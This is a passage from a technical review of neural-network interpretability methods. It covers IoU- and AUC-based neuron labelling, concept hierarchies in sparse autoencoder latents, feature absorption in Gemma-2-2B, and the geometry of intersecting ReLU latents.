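La Rosa and Gilpin state that the best possible IoU would approach 1 if formulas could be arbitrarily long. This requires labels detailed enough to separate the active pixels from the inactive ones, because no formula can distinguish two pixels with the same labels. Researchers limit the length of formulas, usually to three labels, mainly because longer ones are hard to understand. The limit also makes it harder to fit arbitrary activity, but even a two-label formula can join unrelated concepts, as "water OR piano" does. Mu and Andreas gained little beyond ten labels, which suggests that their search could not fit arbitrary activity, but it doesn't show that each of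 the ten labels was justified.

### Weaker activations and untrained networks

The formulas so far describe only the strongest 0.5% of a neuron's activations. La Rosa and colleagues instead cluster all of a neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and search for a three-label formula for each range. To make this search practical, they use the sizes and outlines of a formula's labels to estimate the highest IoU it could have, and calculate the true IoU only for promising formulas. For the usual single range, this reduced the number of formulas scored per neuron from about 39,700 to 129, and the time from about an hour to less than two minutes.

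The table shows averages for ResNet-18. A "default" formula is one made up of colours or very general concepts, such as "black OR blue OR grey".

| Activation range | IoU | Share of active pixels covered | Neurons with a default formula |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0% |

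The formulas with the highest IoU are the least informative. La Rosa and colleagues ran the same search on untrained networks, and all five ranges received default formulas. A formula that could equally describe an untrained neuron is therefore not evidence of a learned concept, even if its IoU is high. Unlike limiting formula length, running the search on an untrained network also shows what score to expect by chance.

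In the middle and upper ranges, weaker activations often went with general concepts such as buildings or sky, and stronger ones with more specific objects. Other neurons responded to unrelated concepts in different ranges, such as one whose formulas included a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of 128 neurons to be polysemantic, far more than the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found. But they used a stricter criterion, counting a neuron as polysemantic unless the formulas for all five ranges were related. They caution that these judgments are subjective.

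### INVERT: scoring by rank

Marking pixels by hand is expensive. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) presents INVERT, which needs only labels for whole images. It averages a neuron's activations over each image to obtain one number, and replaces IoU with the area under the curve (AUC). If every image that fits the formula is paired with every image that doesn't, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the image that fits has the higher activation. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Since AUC depends only on the order of the activations, INVERT needs no activation threshold.

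By contrast, adding stray cases to a good formula lowers its AUC. If the neuron responds to pianos no more than to other images, "OR piano" adds images that activate it more strongly than a random image outside the formula only about half the time. Bykov and colleagues found that the highest AUC usually came from a single class of images, so they could get broader formulas only by requiring each one to cover a minimum share of the dataset. For one neuron, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" had an AUC of 0.96 but covered only 0.3% of the images. A formula for public transport and motor vehicles other than cars covered 1.6%, with an AUC of 0.82.

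The narrow formula may omit much of what the neuron responds to. We can check whether a score detects such omissions by damaging a correct set of labels. Suppose a neuron is equally active on the 100 dog photographs in a set of 10,000, and its activations on the rest are lower and in random order. We first remove half of the dog labels, then restore them and add 100 false ones to randomly chosen photographs of other things.

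| Score | Correct labels | Half the labels removed | 100 false labels added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IoU | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| Share of active images with the label | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Share of labelled images that are active | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

AUC hardly changes when half the labels are missing, because the remaining dogs still rank above nearly everything else. Each of the last two scores misses one kind of damage. IoU detects both, but it also rewarded the piano. La Rosa and colleagues therefore recommend reporting several scores together.

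Bykov and colleagues also test whether the difference in a neuron's activations between images that fit a formula and images that don't is larger than chance would explain. A deliberately poor explanation of one neuron failed the test (p = 0.35), while INVERT's explanations passed. However, passing is weaker evidence if a method tries thousands of formulas and tests only the best one, because a small p-value is then likely unless the test uses new images.

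Another check uses the output neurons of an image classifier. Each one stands for a known class, so a good method should recover that class's name. On three networks with 1,000 output neurons each, INVERT named 73% to 87% of the neurons correctly, and Network Dissection 19% to 20%. The comparison favours INVERT somewhat, because the dataset marked objects only with rectangles and Network Dissection depends on exact outlines. On two networks trained to outline objects, both methods named at least 95% of the neurons correctly. Neurons inside a network have no predefined names, so success on the output neurons may not carry over to them.

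### Choosing the vocabulary

All these methods can use only the labels they are given. Bykov and colleagues studied a neuron whose best label was "African chameleon". They suspected that it responded to Chinese watermarks, which appear on many photographs from the internet, so they added 50 watermarked images to the dataset. The best label became "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let the user write the list of labels. A second network that can outline objects from a written description marks the pixels for each label, and the search for formulas proceeds as before. On a scene-recognition network, the formulas scored about as well as those based on human markings, with an average IoU of 0.079 versus 0.070 in the strongest activation range. But in that range the two approaches shared only 56%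 of their labels, so explanations can differ even when their scores are similar. Some disagreements were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player". In other cases, the images shared a visual pattern that was not on the list.

The benefit was greater for a network trained to identify birds, for which no suitable markings were available. Using a dataset of ordinary scenes instead produced formulas containing "pool table", in one case with an IoU of 0.33, although the network had never been trained on pool tables. La Rosa and Gilpin asked 100 people to rate the concepts' relevance to the task from 1 to 5. The formulas from the scene dataset averaged 1.51, and those from labels chosen for birds averaged 4.30.

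When a formula seems wrong, the user can add a label and repeat the search. One neuron had a formula about trade names, but its images suggested shop windows. After La Rosa and Gilpin added labels for shops, the search produced a formula that included them and had a higher IoU. The search leaves out a new label that doesn't improve the IoU, which gives some protection against wishful thinking. But adding labels can never lower the best possible IoU, so a user who keeps adding them will eventually find one that fits by accident.

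### Testing labels on new images

In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) use a much larger vocabulary, a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. They study a layer of 64 neurons in a network that recognises ten kinds of scene. For each neuron, they collect the images that produce at least 80% of its maximum activation and those that produce at most 20%. A program for concept induction, a form of logical reasoning from examples, then searches for a description that fits the first set and excludes the second. Some descriptions join two classes with AND, such as "mountain AND bushes".

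Coverage measures the fit as the share of images across both sets that the description classifies correctly. It was above 0.96 for every neuron that responded to any image, but high coverage is easy to get when one set is much larger than the other. With five strongly activating images and 995 weak ones, a description that matches no image has a coverage of 0.995.

Dalal and colleagues therefore tested each description on images they had not used to find it. They searched Google Images for the description and counted it as confirmed if at least 80% of the resulting images activated the neuron. The descriptions in this table had almost the same coverage.

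| Description | Coverage in the original images | New images that activate the neuron |
|---|---:|---:|
| skyscraper | 0.992 | 99.4% |
| crosswalk | 0.994 | 88.7% |
| spatula AND nuts | 0.999 | 2.4% |
| paper towels AND jar | 0.999 | 0.0% |

Only 20 of the 50 neurons that responded to any of the original images had a confirmed description. Testing on new images is the best available answer to the objection about fit, because a description that matches by accident will probably fail on them. The result also shows that a good fit is often weak evidence that a description is correct. However, a description could also fail because the first network was given photographs of scenes, while a Google search may return drawings or close-ups.

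Dalal and colleagues required a neuron to respond to images that matched its description but did not require it to ignore others, so a description could pass their test without being specific. They checked specificity separately, using images they had set aside. The "crosswalk" neuron was active on 91% of crosswalk images and 29% of other images. The "building" neuron was active on 81% of building images and 73% of others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The other 19 confirmed neurons did respond significantly more to their own images.

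The same test also cannot show that both halves of an AND are necessary. Pictures of mountains with bushes activate the "mountain AND bushes" neuron, but pictures of mountains without bushes might too. Testing the AND would require images of mountains without bushes and bushes without mountains. Each part of an OR also needs its own test, because a neuron that responds only to water could pass a test for "water OR piano" if most of the new images showed water.

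### Two concepts or one without a name

Even if a neuron passes these tests and responds to both A and B, it may still be unclear whether two concepts share the neuron or whether it detects one pattern that people have no word for. Mu and Andreas found a neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The words seem unrelated, but the images show vertical rails, which the dataset did not label. They counted this neuron as meaningful, and one with the formula "operating room OR castle OR bathroom" as polysemantic.

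The number of neurons counted as polysemantic depends heavily on such judgments. If Mu and Andreas had judged by the words alone, they would have added the 28 neurons whose concepts share only a visual pattern to the 40 they counted as polysemantic, raising the share from 31% to 53%. A more imaginative observer might find a pattern in some of the 40, much as Cammarata did for the neuron that responds to cats and cars.

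Almost any two things have something in common, so an observer can nearly always propose a shared pattern. A useful proposal should also predict the neuron's response to new inputs. If the neuron detects vertical rails, it should respond to a balcony railing or a cattle grid, and it should stop responding to a picture of a bus when the vertical bars are removed. If it instead responds to cradles, buses and fire escapes as separate concepts, the railing should have little effect. The watermark neuron passed this kind of test, because a single new label replaced a misleading old one and predicted the activations almost perfectly.

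The distinction may matter less for the rest of the network than for the observer. A neuron passes on one number, whether A or B produced it. The neuron that responds to both clean rooms and igloos supports the answer "clean room" in either case, so an igloo in a corridor could lead ResNet-18 to classify the image as a clean room. Other neurons have to supply any information about which of the two is present.

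## Union: building a broader parent concept

Union can describe an existing neuron, as in the formula "water OR river", or build a concept for which nobody has found a neuron. For example, someone with neuron groups for "basket" and "shopping cart" might combine them into the broader parent concept "container". The result depends on whether one combines images or neurons, and on how one reads the combined neurons.

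### Four routes from baskets to containers

In the invented data, the group {n1, n3} selects the four baskets and {n1, n2, n4} selects the four carts, both under the all-of reading. There are four simple ways to combine them:

| Route | Calculation | Images selected |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the images | {b1 to b4} ∪ {c1 to c4} | 8: the baskets and carts |
| Pool the neurons, any-of reading | at least one of n1, n2, n3, n4 | 11: everything, including the bicycle, aisle and bucket |
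| Pool the neurons, all-of reading | n1, n2, n3 and n4 together | none |
| Keep only the shared neurons | {n1, n3} ∩ {n1, n2, n4} = {n1} | 8: the baskets and carts |

The any-of reading selects too many images because n3 helps define a basket only in combination with n1. On its own, n3 selects the bucket, just as n2 selects the aisle and n4 selects the bicycle. The all-of reading selects nothing because no image activates both the handle neuron and the wheel neuron.

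The first and last routes agree only because the sample is small. Suppose we add a photograph of a full dustbin, which activates n1 and no other neuron. The pooled images are still the eight baskets and carts, but n1 now selects nine images. Pooling includes only the known kinds of container, while the shared neuron includes anything that has the features baskets and carts share. The better choice depends on whether the analyst wants the concept "basket or cart" or the broader concept "container".

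Applying the first route to new images requires a rule that accepts an image if it activates all of {n1, n3} or all of {n1, n2, n4}. This rule is a union of two intersections, unlike a rule that accepts an image if it activates any of the four neurons. Cao and colleagues also pool examples when they name a neuron group by the union of its members' features. However, the signature of a single photograph of a basket next to a cart need not be the union of the two separate signatures.

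The last method works only if at least one neuron responds to both child concepts. Otherwise it selects every image, as with the bicycle and the empty aisle.

### The concept lattice and its join

Formal concept analysis has a standard operation for the last route. A formal concept pairs a closed set of inputs A with its group of neurons M, and it is broader than another if its set of inputs contains the other's. Ordered this way, the formal concepts form the concept lattice. The lattice for the basket data has ten formal concepts, ranging from the top one, which pairs all eleven images with no neurons, to the bottom one, which pairs no images with all four neurons.

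Any two formal concepts (A, M) and (B, N) have a meet, the broadest formal concept below both, and a join, the narrowest one above both:

(A, M) ∧ (B, N) = (A ∩ B, f(A ∩ B)),
(A, M) ∨ (B, N) = (g(M ∩ N), M ∩ N).

The join of two formal concepts consists of the neurons they share and every input that activates all of those neurons. Since f(A ∪ B) = f(A) ∩ f(B) = M ∩ N, the join's inputs are the closure of A ∪ B, which contains the pooled inputs and sometimes others. For baskets and carts, the join's inputs are the eight images already found through n1. The activating sets of n3 (baskets and bucket) and n4 (carts and bicycle) contain ten images in total, but the two formal concepts share no neuron, so their join also includes the empty aisle.

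Endres and Földiák introduced these lattices to the study of neural recordings. Earlier decoding methods were meant to identify the picture an animal had seen, whereas a lattice shows how the responses group the pictures. In a follow-up paper, *An application of formal concept analysis to semantic neural decoding*, Endres, Földiák and Priss (2009) reported signs of a hierarchical representation of faces and of a "product-of-experts" code. In such a code, each cell sets a fairly broad condition and only the combination is specific, so removing cells from it gives a broader concept.

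Even a random table of activations has joins, so researchers looking for parent concepts in a trained network have to compare the joins they find with human categories or with the joins expected by chance.

### Neurons for "mammal" in an image network

An early attempt is that of Wang, Lee and Qi (2022), in *HINT*. They studied image classifiers whose training labels were narrow classes such as "Husky" and "Persian cat", never "mammal" or "animal". They took the broader concepts from WordNet, a database of relations between words, so the examples of a parent were the pooled images of its classes. Their method has three steps:

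1. Find the parts of each image that most influence the network's output for the concept, and record the neurons' activations there.
2. Train a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of activations, to separate these parts from those for other concepts and from backgrounds.
3. Give each neuron a Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much one member contributes to a team.

The method estimates a neuron's Shapley value by repeatedly drawing a random set of other neurons, scrambling the activations of the rest, and measuring how much the classifier's output changes when that neuron joins the set. This gives credit to a neuron that is useless alone but helpful in combination. The ten highest-scoring neurons represent the concept.

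In a late layer of VGG19, neuron 445 contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also contributed to "canine". Some neurons contributed to several children of the same parent, as neurons 322 and 347 did for reptiles and birds. But neuron 199 contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the classifier for birds also responded to the wheels of cars. Grouping concepts by shared neurons can therefore produce a parent concept that would not appear in an ordinary taxonomy.

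The classifier for "mammal" had an F1 of 0.04 in an early layer and about 0.8 in the late one. Wang and colleagues also used classifiers for "animal" to locate birds in photographs, keeping only the neurons with the highest scores. In one layer of VGG16, they located the bird in 66.6% of images using 10% of the neurons, and did no better using 80%. In a layer of ResNet50, going from 10% to 80% of the neurons raised accuracy from 60.2% to 80.2%, which suggests that information about "animal" is spread over most of that layer.

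These results show that a weighted sum of neurons can separate the pooled mammal images from other images. They are weaker evidence that the network groups mammals together, because a linear classifier might also recognise an arbitrary collection of classes. Comparing "mammal" with random collections of the same number of classes would show how much of the F1 score depends on the hierarchy.

### Neurons that "dog", "cat" and "animal" share

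In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) compared real hierarchies with shuffled ones. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and ten domains, each with a parent and four children. The "animal" domain, for example, contained "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah".

For each concept, Fedzechkina and colleagues had another language model write 400 sentences that contained it, and compared these with 1,000 sentences about other concepts. They scored every neuron by its average precision, which is high if the concept's sentences activate the neuron more strongly than the others do, and called neurons that scored above 0.5 "expert neurons". Ranking the sentences at random would give a score of about 0.29, the share of sentences that contain the concept. In a pilot study, repeating the selection with different sentences gave largely the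 same experts, with a typical Jaccard similarity of about 0.8.

Let E(c) be the expert neurons for concept c. The test takes the experts that all four children share and asks what percentage of them are also experts for the parent:

100 × |E(parent) ∩ E(child₁) ∩ … ∩ E(child₄)| / |E(child₁) ∩ … ∩ E(child₄)|.

In the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the result was 42% for "animal" and ranged across domains from 32% for "occupation" to 76% for "sport". With four random children for each parent, such as "jacket", "liver", "doctor" and "red" for "animal", no domain exceeded 10%. With the children of a random domain instead, such as four kinds of clothing, none exceeded 15%.

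A figure below 100% isn't evidence against a hierarchy. Dogs, cats, horses and cheetahs are all four-legged mammals, so they may share neurons unrelated to fish or insects. In an exact hierarchy, every neuron for "animal" would also be a neuron for each child concept, but the formula doesn't measure what share of "animal" neurons meet this condition.

The shuffled lists rule out chance as the cause of the overlap, but not general relatedness. In the largest model, the overlap between expert groups correlated at 0.79 with human similarity ratings across 1,000 word pairs, close to the agreement between people (0.84). Overlap therefore measures how closely two concepts are related, whichever is broader. Child concepts such as "dog" and "cat" overlapped more with each other than with "animal". A stricter control would replace "animal" with a related word that is not a parent, such as "veterinarian".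 Fedzechkina and colleagues did not test whether activating the shared neurons would make the model write about animals in general.

### Broader and narrower latents in Gemma-2-2B

Inclusion between activating sets has a direction, unlike overlap, so it can distinguish a parent from a sibling. Zhang and colleagues test for inclusion in 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, using 168,964 tokens (words and word fragments) as input. They count one set as inside another if at least 70% of its members also belong to the other, because few latents are nested exactly.

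One test starts from the latents and uses no human labels. The upper latent of a child latent is the smallest latent whose activating set contains the child's activating set in this relaxed sense. For example, the Reuters and CNN latents share a news media latent as their upper latent. To check these pairs, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write a short rule for each latent from sample tokens, then decide which new tokens satisfied the rule. A pair passed if the child's tokens satisfied the upper latent's rule and the upper latent's other tokens did not satisfy the child's rule. In the control, another latent of the same size replaced the upper latent.

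| Share of tokens that activate the upper latent | Pairs tested | Pairs that passed | Control pairs that passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 1% | 40 | 70% | 0% |
| 1% to 10% | 37 | 32% | 0% |
| Over 10% | 37 | 3% | 0% |

When the upper latent is specific, the pair usually represents a broader concept and a narrower one within it, although with only 40 pairs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%. But 87% of the latents that have an upper latent lie under one that is active on more than 10% of tokens. A latent this wide contains many smaller ones but doesn't represent a category they belong to. Analysts who build a hierarchy from inclusions should therefore report the share of tokens on which each parent is active.

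The rules for specific upper latents also fit unevenly. On average, they accepted 81% of the child's tokens but only 35% of the tokens where the upper latent was active and the child was not. So a rule like "news media" may describe the parent better where it overlaps with the child than elsewhere.

### Looking for human hierarchies among the latents

The reverse test starts from 1,628 human concepts. Most concern spelling, such as "starts with s", and some are word lists, such as the days of the week. Zhang and colleagues assign each concept the smallest latent that is active on at least 70% of the concept's tokens. They then take pairs in which one concept contains the other, such as "starts with s" and "starts with st", and check whether the two latents are nested in the same way.

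Across 58,104 cases (1,614 pairs in each of the 36 SAEs), only 0.8% stayed strictly nested. The table shows the outcomes in percent, including controls that replace the child with a random subset of the parent. The remaining cases were nested in reverse.

| Pair | Strictly nested | Both get the same latent | Not nested | No suitable latent for the parent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All pairs | 0.8 | 39.4 | 29.3 | 30.1 |
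| Two-letter prefix within a letter | 0.3 | 38.2 | 26.8 | 34.3 |
| Control: random subset of the letter | 0.1 | 64.1 | 1.4 | 34.3 |
| Word list within its group (weekdays within "time") | 12.4 | 20.7 | 59.8 | 6.6 |
| Control: random subset of the group | 0.8 | 79.0 | 13.4 | 6.6 |

When the parent has a suitable latent, that latent also covers the child in 78% to 98% of cases, depending on the type of pair, so the 0.8% figure does not mean that parents fail to cover their children. The hierarchy breaks down because the child either has no smaller latent of its own or has one that is not nested in the parent's. Size alone does not explain the second outcome, since a random subset of a letter, used as a control, is "not nested" in only 1.4% of cases.

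The prefix "tw" shows how this happens. The latent assigned to a letter usually activates when that letter is near the start of a token, even if it isn't first, so tokens that begin with "tw" activate the latents for both "t" and "w". In one SAE the latent for "w" is smaller, so it becomes the latent for "tw", although only 6% of the tokens that activate it also activate the latent for "t". Among these latents "tw" has two parents, rather than the one it would have in a human taxonomy of first letters.

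Similarly, among word lists, weekdays and months have their own latents, but these mostly lie outside the latent assigned to "time". Pooling the weekday and month latents would therefore produce a different concept from the "time" latent.

The 70% and 0.8% results are compatible because a language model can invent a description for any set of tokens in the first test, while the second test is limited to the latents the SAE has. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the SAE reorganises the human hierarchy instead of copying it. This evidence comes from isolated tokens, so it covers spelling and word meaning but not concepts that depend on a whole sentence.

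### A hierarchy in data without one

Inclusion can also arise when the data contain no hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on twelve artificial concepts, each a cluster of points in a plane. Some clusters partly overlapped, but none was a parent of another. The researchers then computed each concept's closure from its training examples.

The closures of clusters near the centre contained 92% to 95% of their neighbours further out, while the closures of the outer clusters contained only 70% to 73% of their inner neighbours. The inner clusters therefore looked like parents, although the labels did not define them as parents.

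Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the directions the latents learn. If most ReLU latents are active on the side of their boundary line that faces away from the centre, a latent that is active on an inner cluster will tend to stay active further out. A latent for an outer cluster can exclude the inner one by having its boundary line between the two.

False parents also lead to wrong names. For each concept, Zhang and colleagues selected a group of latents and named the group after the concept it matched best. The name differed from the original concept in at least 80% of cases for parent concepts, but in less than 5% for child concepts. Inclusion between activating sets therefore needs a separate check, such as the one with rules and new tokens, before anyone treats it as a relation between meanings.

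### Feature absorption

A parent latent can also fail to activate on inputs that belong to its concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) attributes one form of this, which it calls feature absorption, to the penalty that keeps SAE activations sparse. If "short" always occurs with "starts with S", the SAE can represent both with a single latent. The latent for "short" then also carries the first-letter information, and the latent for "starts with S" stays inactive.

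"A is for Absorption" first produced feature absorption in artificial data with four features, each a direction in a 50-dimensional space. An SAE with four latents recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 was active only when feature 1 was absent, and the latent for feature 1 added both directions to the reconstruction.

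Training favours this solution because it lowers the penalty. Suppose both features are present with strength 1, at right angles to each other, and each latent's direction has length 1. Two separate latents each need an activation of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. One latent that points halfway between the features needs an activation of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both solutions reconstruct the input perfectly, so the single latent has the lower loss.

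Chanin and colleagues then found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 detects tokens that start with S with an F1 of 0.81, but on "short" it is inactive and latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active. Latent 1085's direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's does, but its activation is about five times as large, so the two latents make similar contributions.

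They tested this by asking the model for the first letter of "short". Switching off latent 1085, the latent for "short", affected the answer far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, switching it off had no significant effect. The information about the first letter therefore reached the model through this latent.

Absorption can prevent us from building a parent concept by keeping only shared neurons. Suppose an SAE for the basket images has a "container" latent p that is active only on the carts, while a "basket" latent q carries the container information for the baskets. If p and q replace n1 in the table, the baskets share {q, n3} and the carts share {p, n2, n4}. The two groups have no latent in common, so their join contains all eleven images. The any-of group {p, q} still selects exactly the eight baskets and carts.

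### Overlap instead of parent and child

Chanin and colleagues describe the absorbing latent as representing a child of the concept it absorbs. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two latents more often represent overlapping concepts, neither of which contains the other. In one SAE, the parent latent for "s" misses 682 of the test tokens that start with the letter. Another latent absorbs 306 of these, but it responds to "st" anywhere in a token, as in "isStatic" and "RestController". Only 56% of the tokens it responds to start with "s".

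They found 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 SAEs. None had an activating set that lay inside its parent's, and in 99.99% of cases neither set contained the other. This alone is weak evidence against the standard account, because absorption makes the parent inactive where the absorbing latent is active. Even in Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, where feature 1 is a child by construction, the activating sets of the two latents do not overlap.

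About half of the absorbing latents' tokens did not start with the letter whose direction the latents carried, whereas all of a true child's tokens would. Many of these latents stood for a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar", "hjem" and "zuhause", the last of which does not start with "h". The latent for variants of "short", however, fits the standard account, so both kinds of absorption seem to occur.

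The overlap account allows the parent to keep some of its response. In Top-K SAEs with K = 20, the parent's score was positive, but too low to make the top 20, on 85% to 96% of the tokens where only a child latent was active. A random latent's score was positive on only 2% to 12% of those tokens. With K of 80 or more, however, the parent's median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so allowing a few more active latents would not have made it active.

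### Recovering the parent by union

In simple cases, adding one latent is enough. The any-of group {6510, 1085} covers "short" as well as the tokens that latent 6510 detects. A union also works for feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". The union of their activating sets covers tokens that start with either form of the letter.

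Larger cases show why the join is a poor substitute for the union. Zhang and colleagues took the tokens that represented a letter in an SAE with about 4,000 latents and looked for fragments of this set in an SAE with about 65,000 latents. They counted a latent as a fragment if at least half of its tokens were in the original set. The median letter had 579 fragments, and together they covered 75% of the set. To approximate the join, the researchers looked for the smallest latent whose activating set contained 90% of the fragments' union. That activating set was eleven times as large as the union.

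Absorption is harder to repair than a split into two, because the missed tokens are spread thinly across many latents. Zhang and colleagues already represent each letter by a small union, starting with the latent whose direction best matches the letter and adding up to ten more, each only if it raises the union's F1 by more than 0.03. In the sparsest SAEs with about 65,000 latents, other latents still absorbed 22% to 32% of the tokens that should have activated the union. A typical absorbing latent accounted for only about 1% of the tokens the parent missed, too few to pass the threshold. Lowering the threshold would recover more of the missed tokens, but also add tokens that don't belong to the letter.

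A denser SAE, in which more latents are active on each token, reduces the need for a union. With 40 latents active per token, a parent latent was active only 41% of the time when one of its children was. This rose to 91% with 160 active latents and 99% with 640. At 640, however, the latent for one letter was active on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters, so it no longer stood for that letter.

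No union of absorbing latents can recover all the missing tokens. Other latents absorbed only 19% of the tokens that a letter's assigned latent missed. Many of the rest were non-English words, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-" and "meN-". In one check, other latents absorbed 7 of 327 such verbs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the misses to the model itself, which encodes the first letter of these words only weakly.

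## Intersection: narrowing a concept by requiring several neurons

Under the all-of reading, a group of neurons selects the intersection of its members' activating sets. In the basket data, n2 (shop shelves) responds to eight images and n3 (carrying handle) to five. Only b1, b2 and b3 activate both, so the group {n2, n3} stands for something like "basket in a shop". Neither neuron is specific to this concept, because n2 also responds to the carts and n3 to the bucket. AND joins neurons here, whereas in formulas over human labels it joins labels to describe one neuron.

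Narrowing a set can improve or worsen its match to a label. Requiring n1 as well as n3 gives an exact match for "basket", but requiring n2 instead of n1 lowers F1 from 0.89 for n3 alone to 0.86, because it removes one of the baskets along with the bucket.

The general rule follows from the definition of F1. Suppose the new neuron removes a correct inputs and r incorrect ones from the set that the group selects. F1 then rises exactly when

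a / (a + r) < F1 / 2,

where F1 is the score before the addition. At an F1 of 0.4, correct inputs must make up less than a fifth of those removed. At 0.9, they can make up almost 45%.

### The shape of an intersection

A ReLU latent activates on a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes JumpReLU SAEs as learning a separate threshold for each latent. Changing the threshold only shifts the boundary, so these latents also activate on half-spaces.

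An intersection of half-spaces is always convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If two points activate a latent, its score anywhere between them is a weighted average of two positive numbers, so it is also positive. Therefore, if two points activate every latent in a group, every point between them does too. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) point out in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* that a union of convex sets is not always convex. For example, two separate round clusters are each convex, but their union leaves out the space between them.

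### When one latent is enough and when several are

Zhang and colleagues use this geometry to determine which concepts latents can select exactly. Let C be the inputs that belong to a concept and D all the other inputs in the data. The convex hull Conv(C) is the smallest convex set that contains C. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The symbol cl means that a set's boundary points are included, which makes no difference for a finite sample.

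- One ReLU latent can separate C from D if and only if Conv(C) ∩ cl(Conv(D)) = ∅.
- A finite group of ReLU latents, under the all-of reading, can separate C from D if and only if Conv(C) ∩ cl(D) = ∅.

A single latent can separate a concept from all other inputs only if the convex hulls of the two sets don't overlap, whereas several latents together can do so as long as no outside input lies in the concept's hull.

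Suppose eight clusters of points lie in a plane, one in the middle and seven in a ring around it. No straight line can separate the middle cluster from all the others, because it lies inside their convex hull. But we can draw a line between the middle cluster and each of its neighbours, and give each line a latent that is active on the middle cluster's side. Each latent is also active on some other neighbours, so each is polysemantic, but only the middle cluster activates all seven. Three lines forming a triangle around the middle cluster might also be enough.

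Suppose that one label covers the whole ring but not the middle cluster. The ring's hull includes the middle, so any intersection that contains the ring also contains the middle cluster, however many latents it uses. Requirements such as "latent 5 is not active" do not help, because the other side of a flat boundary is also a half-space. The analyst would need a union, such as one group of latents for each cluster in the ring.

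The proof of the second condition uses the same idea as the drawing. A flat boundary can separate the concept's hull from any outside input that is not in it. A finite sample therefore needs at most one latent per outside input, and Zhang and colleagues show that a finite number is also enough for continuous regions. The result does not guarantee that training will produce these latents.

Concepts in the training data can also fail the condition. Zhang and colleagues mention hierarchies as a likely case, because the rest of a parent concept may lie partly inside the hull of the child. Tětková and colleagues measured how convex the classes in real networks are. They took pairs of inputs that a network assigned to the same class, and fed ten evenly spaced points between their activations into the remaining layers. The convexity score is the share of these points that the network assigned to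 the same class. It was clearly higher than for random labels in networks for images, sound, text, movement data and blood cells, and it generally rose with further training on the classes.

This suggests that the condition is often nearly met, but the test used the networks' predicted classes. A human label that a network often gets wrong could be much less convex. The predicted classes are also convex by construction in the last layer, so high scores there are not evidence of what the network has learned.

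Even a convex concept may need many latents if its shape is rounded. For a smooth region in r dimensions, with r at least 2, Zhang and colleagues show that m well-placed latents can reduce the error at a rate of m^(−2/(r−1)). Halving this bound on the error takes twice as many latents in three dimensions and sixteen times as many in nine.

### How many concepts groups can name

Groups provide many more possible names than single latents. If every concept gets its own group of at most k latents from a total of d, then Zhang and colleagues give the upper limit

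number of concepts ≤ (d choose 1) + (d choose 2) + … + (d choose k).

With 1,000 latents, there are 1,000 groups of one, 499,500 groups of two and about 166 million groups of three. Naming a million concepts requires a million latents if each concept gets its own, but only 1,414 if groups can have up to two members and 182 if they can have up to three.

The formula counts groups, but different groups can select the same set of inputs, and some select none. In the basket data, for example, {n1, n4} and {n2, n4} both select the four carts, and {n3, n4} selects nothing. In a Top-K SAE, every group with more than K members selects nothing, however many latents the SAE has. Even a group that selects a distinct, nonempty set may not match any concept that people recognize or the network uses.

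Sharing neurons between groups also creates false alarms. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a constructed network in which small groups of neurons each compute an AND. A neuron for "x₃ AND x₆" outputs ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. As the number of features grows, the groups start to overlap. In one example, a single neuron serves both "x₂ AND x₄" and "x₇ AND x₉". If this neuron adds all four inputs and subtracts 1, it is also active when only x₂ and x₇ are present, although neither AND is true. Ruling out the false alarm then depends on the other neurons in each group, and becomes less reliable as the groups overlap more.

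### F1 as the group grows

Zhang and colleagues measured how much groups of latents help in trained SAEs. For each concept, they ranked the latents by individual F1, intersected the activating sets of the top N, and computed the F1 of the intersection on test data. They used artificial clusters in a plane, ten classes of photographs from the Imagenette dataset, and sentences from Yelp reviews labelled with one to five stars. Tench, one of the Imagenette classes in the table, is a fish.

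| Concept | SAE | F1, one latent | F1, group | Latents in group |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Surrounded cluster | ReLU | 0.405 | 0.887 | 7 |
| Surrounded cluster | Top-K | 0.441 | 0.958 | 3 |
| Outer cluster | ReLU | 0.475 | 0.996 | 3 |
| Tench | ReLU | 0.446 | 0.768 | 5 |
| One-star sentences | ReLU | 0.541 | 0.590 | 3 |

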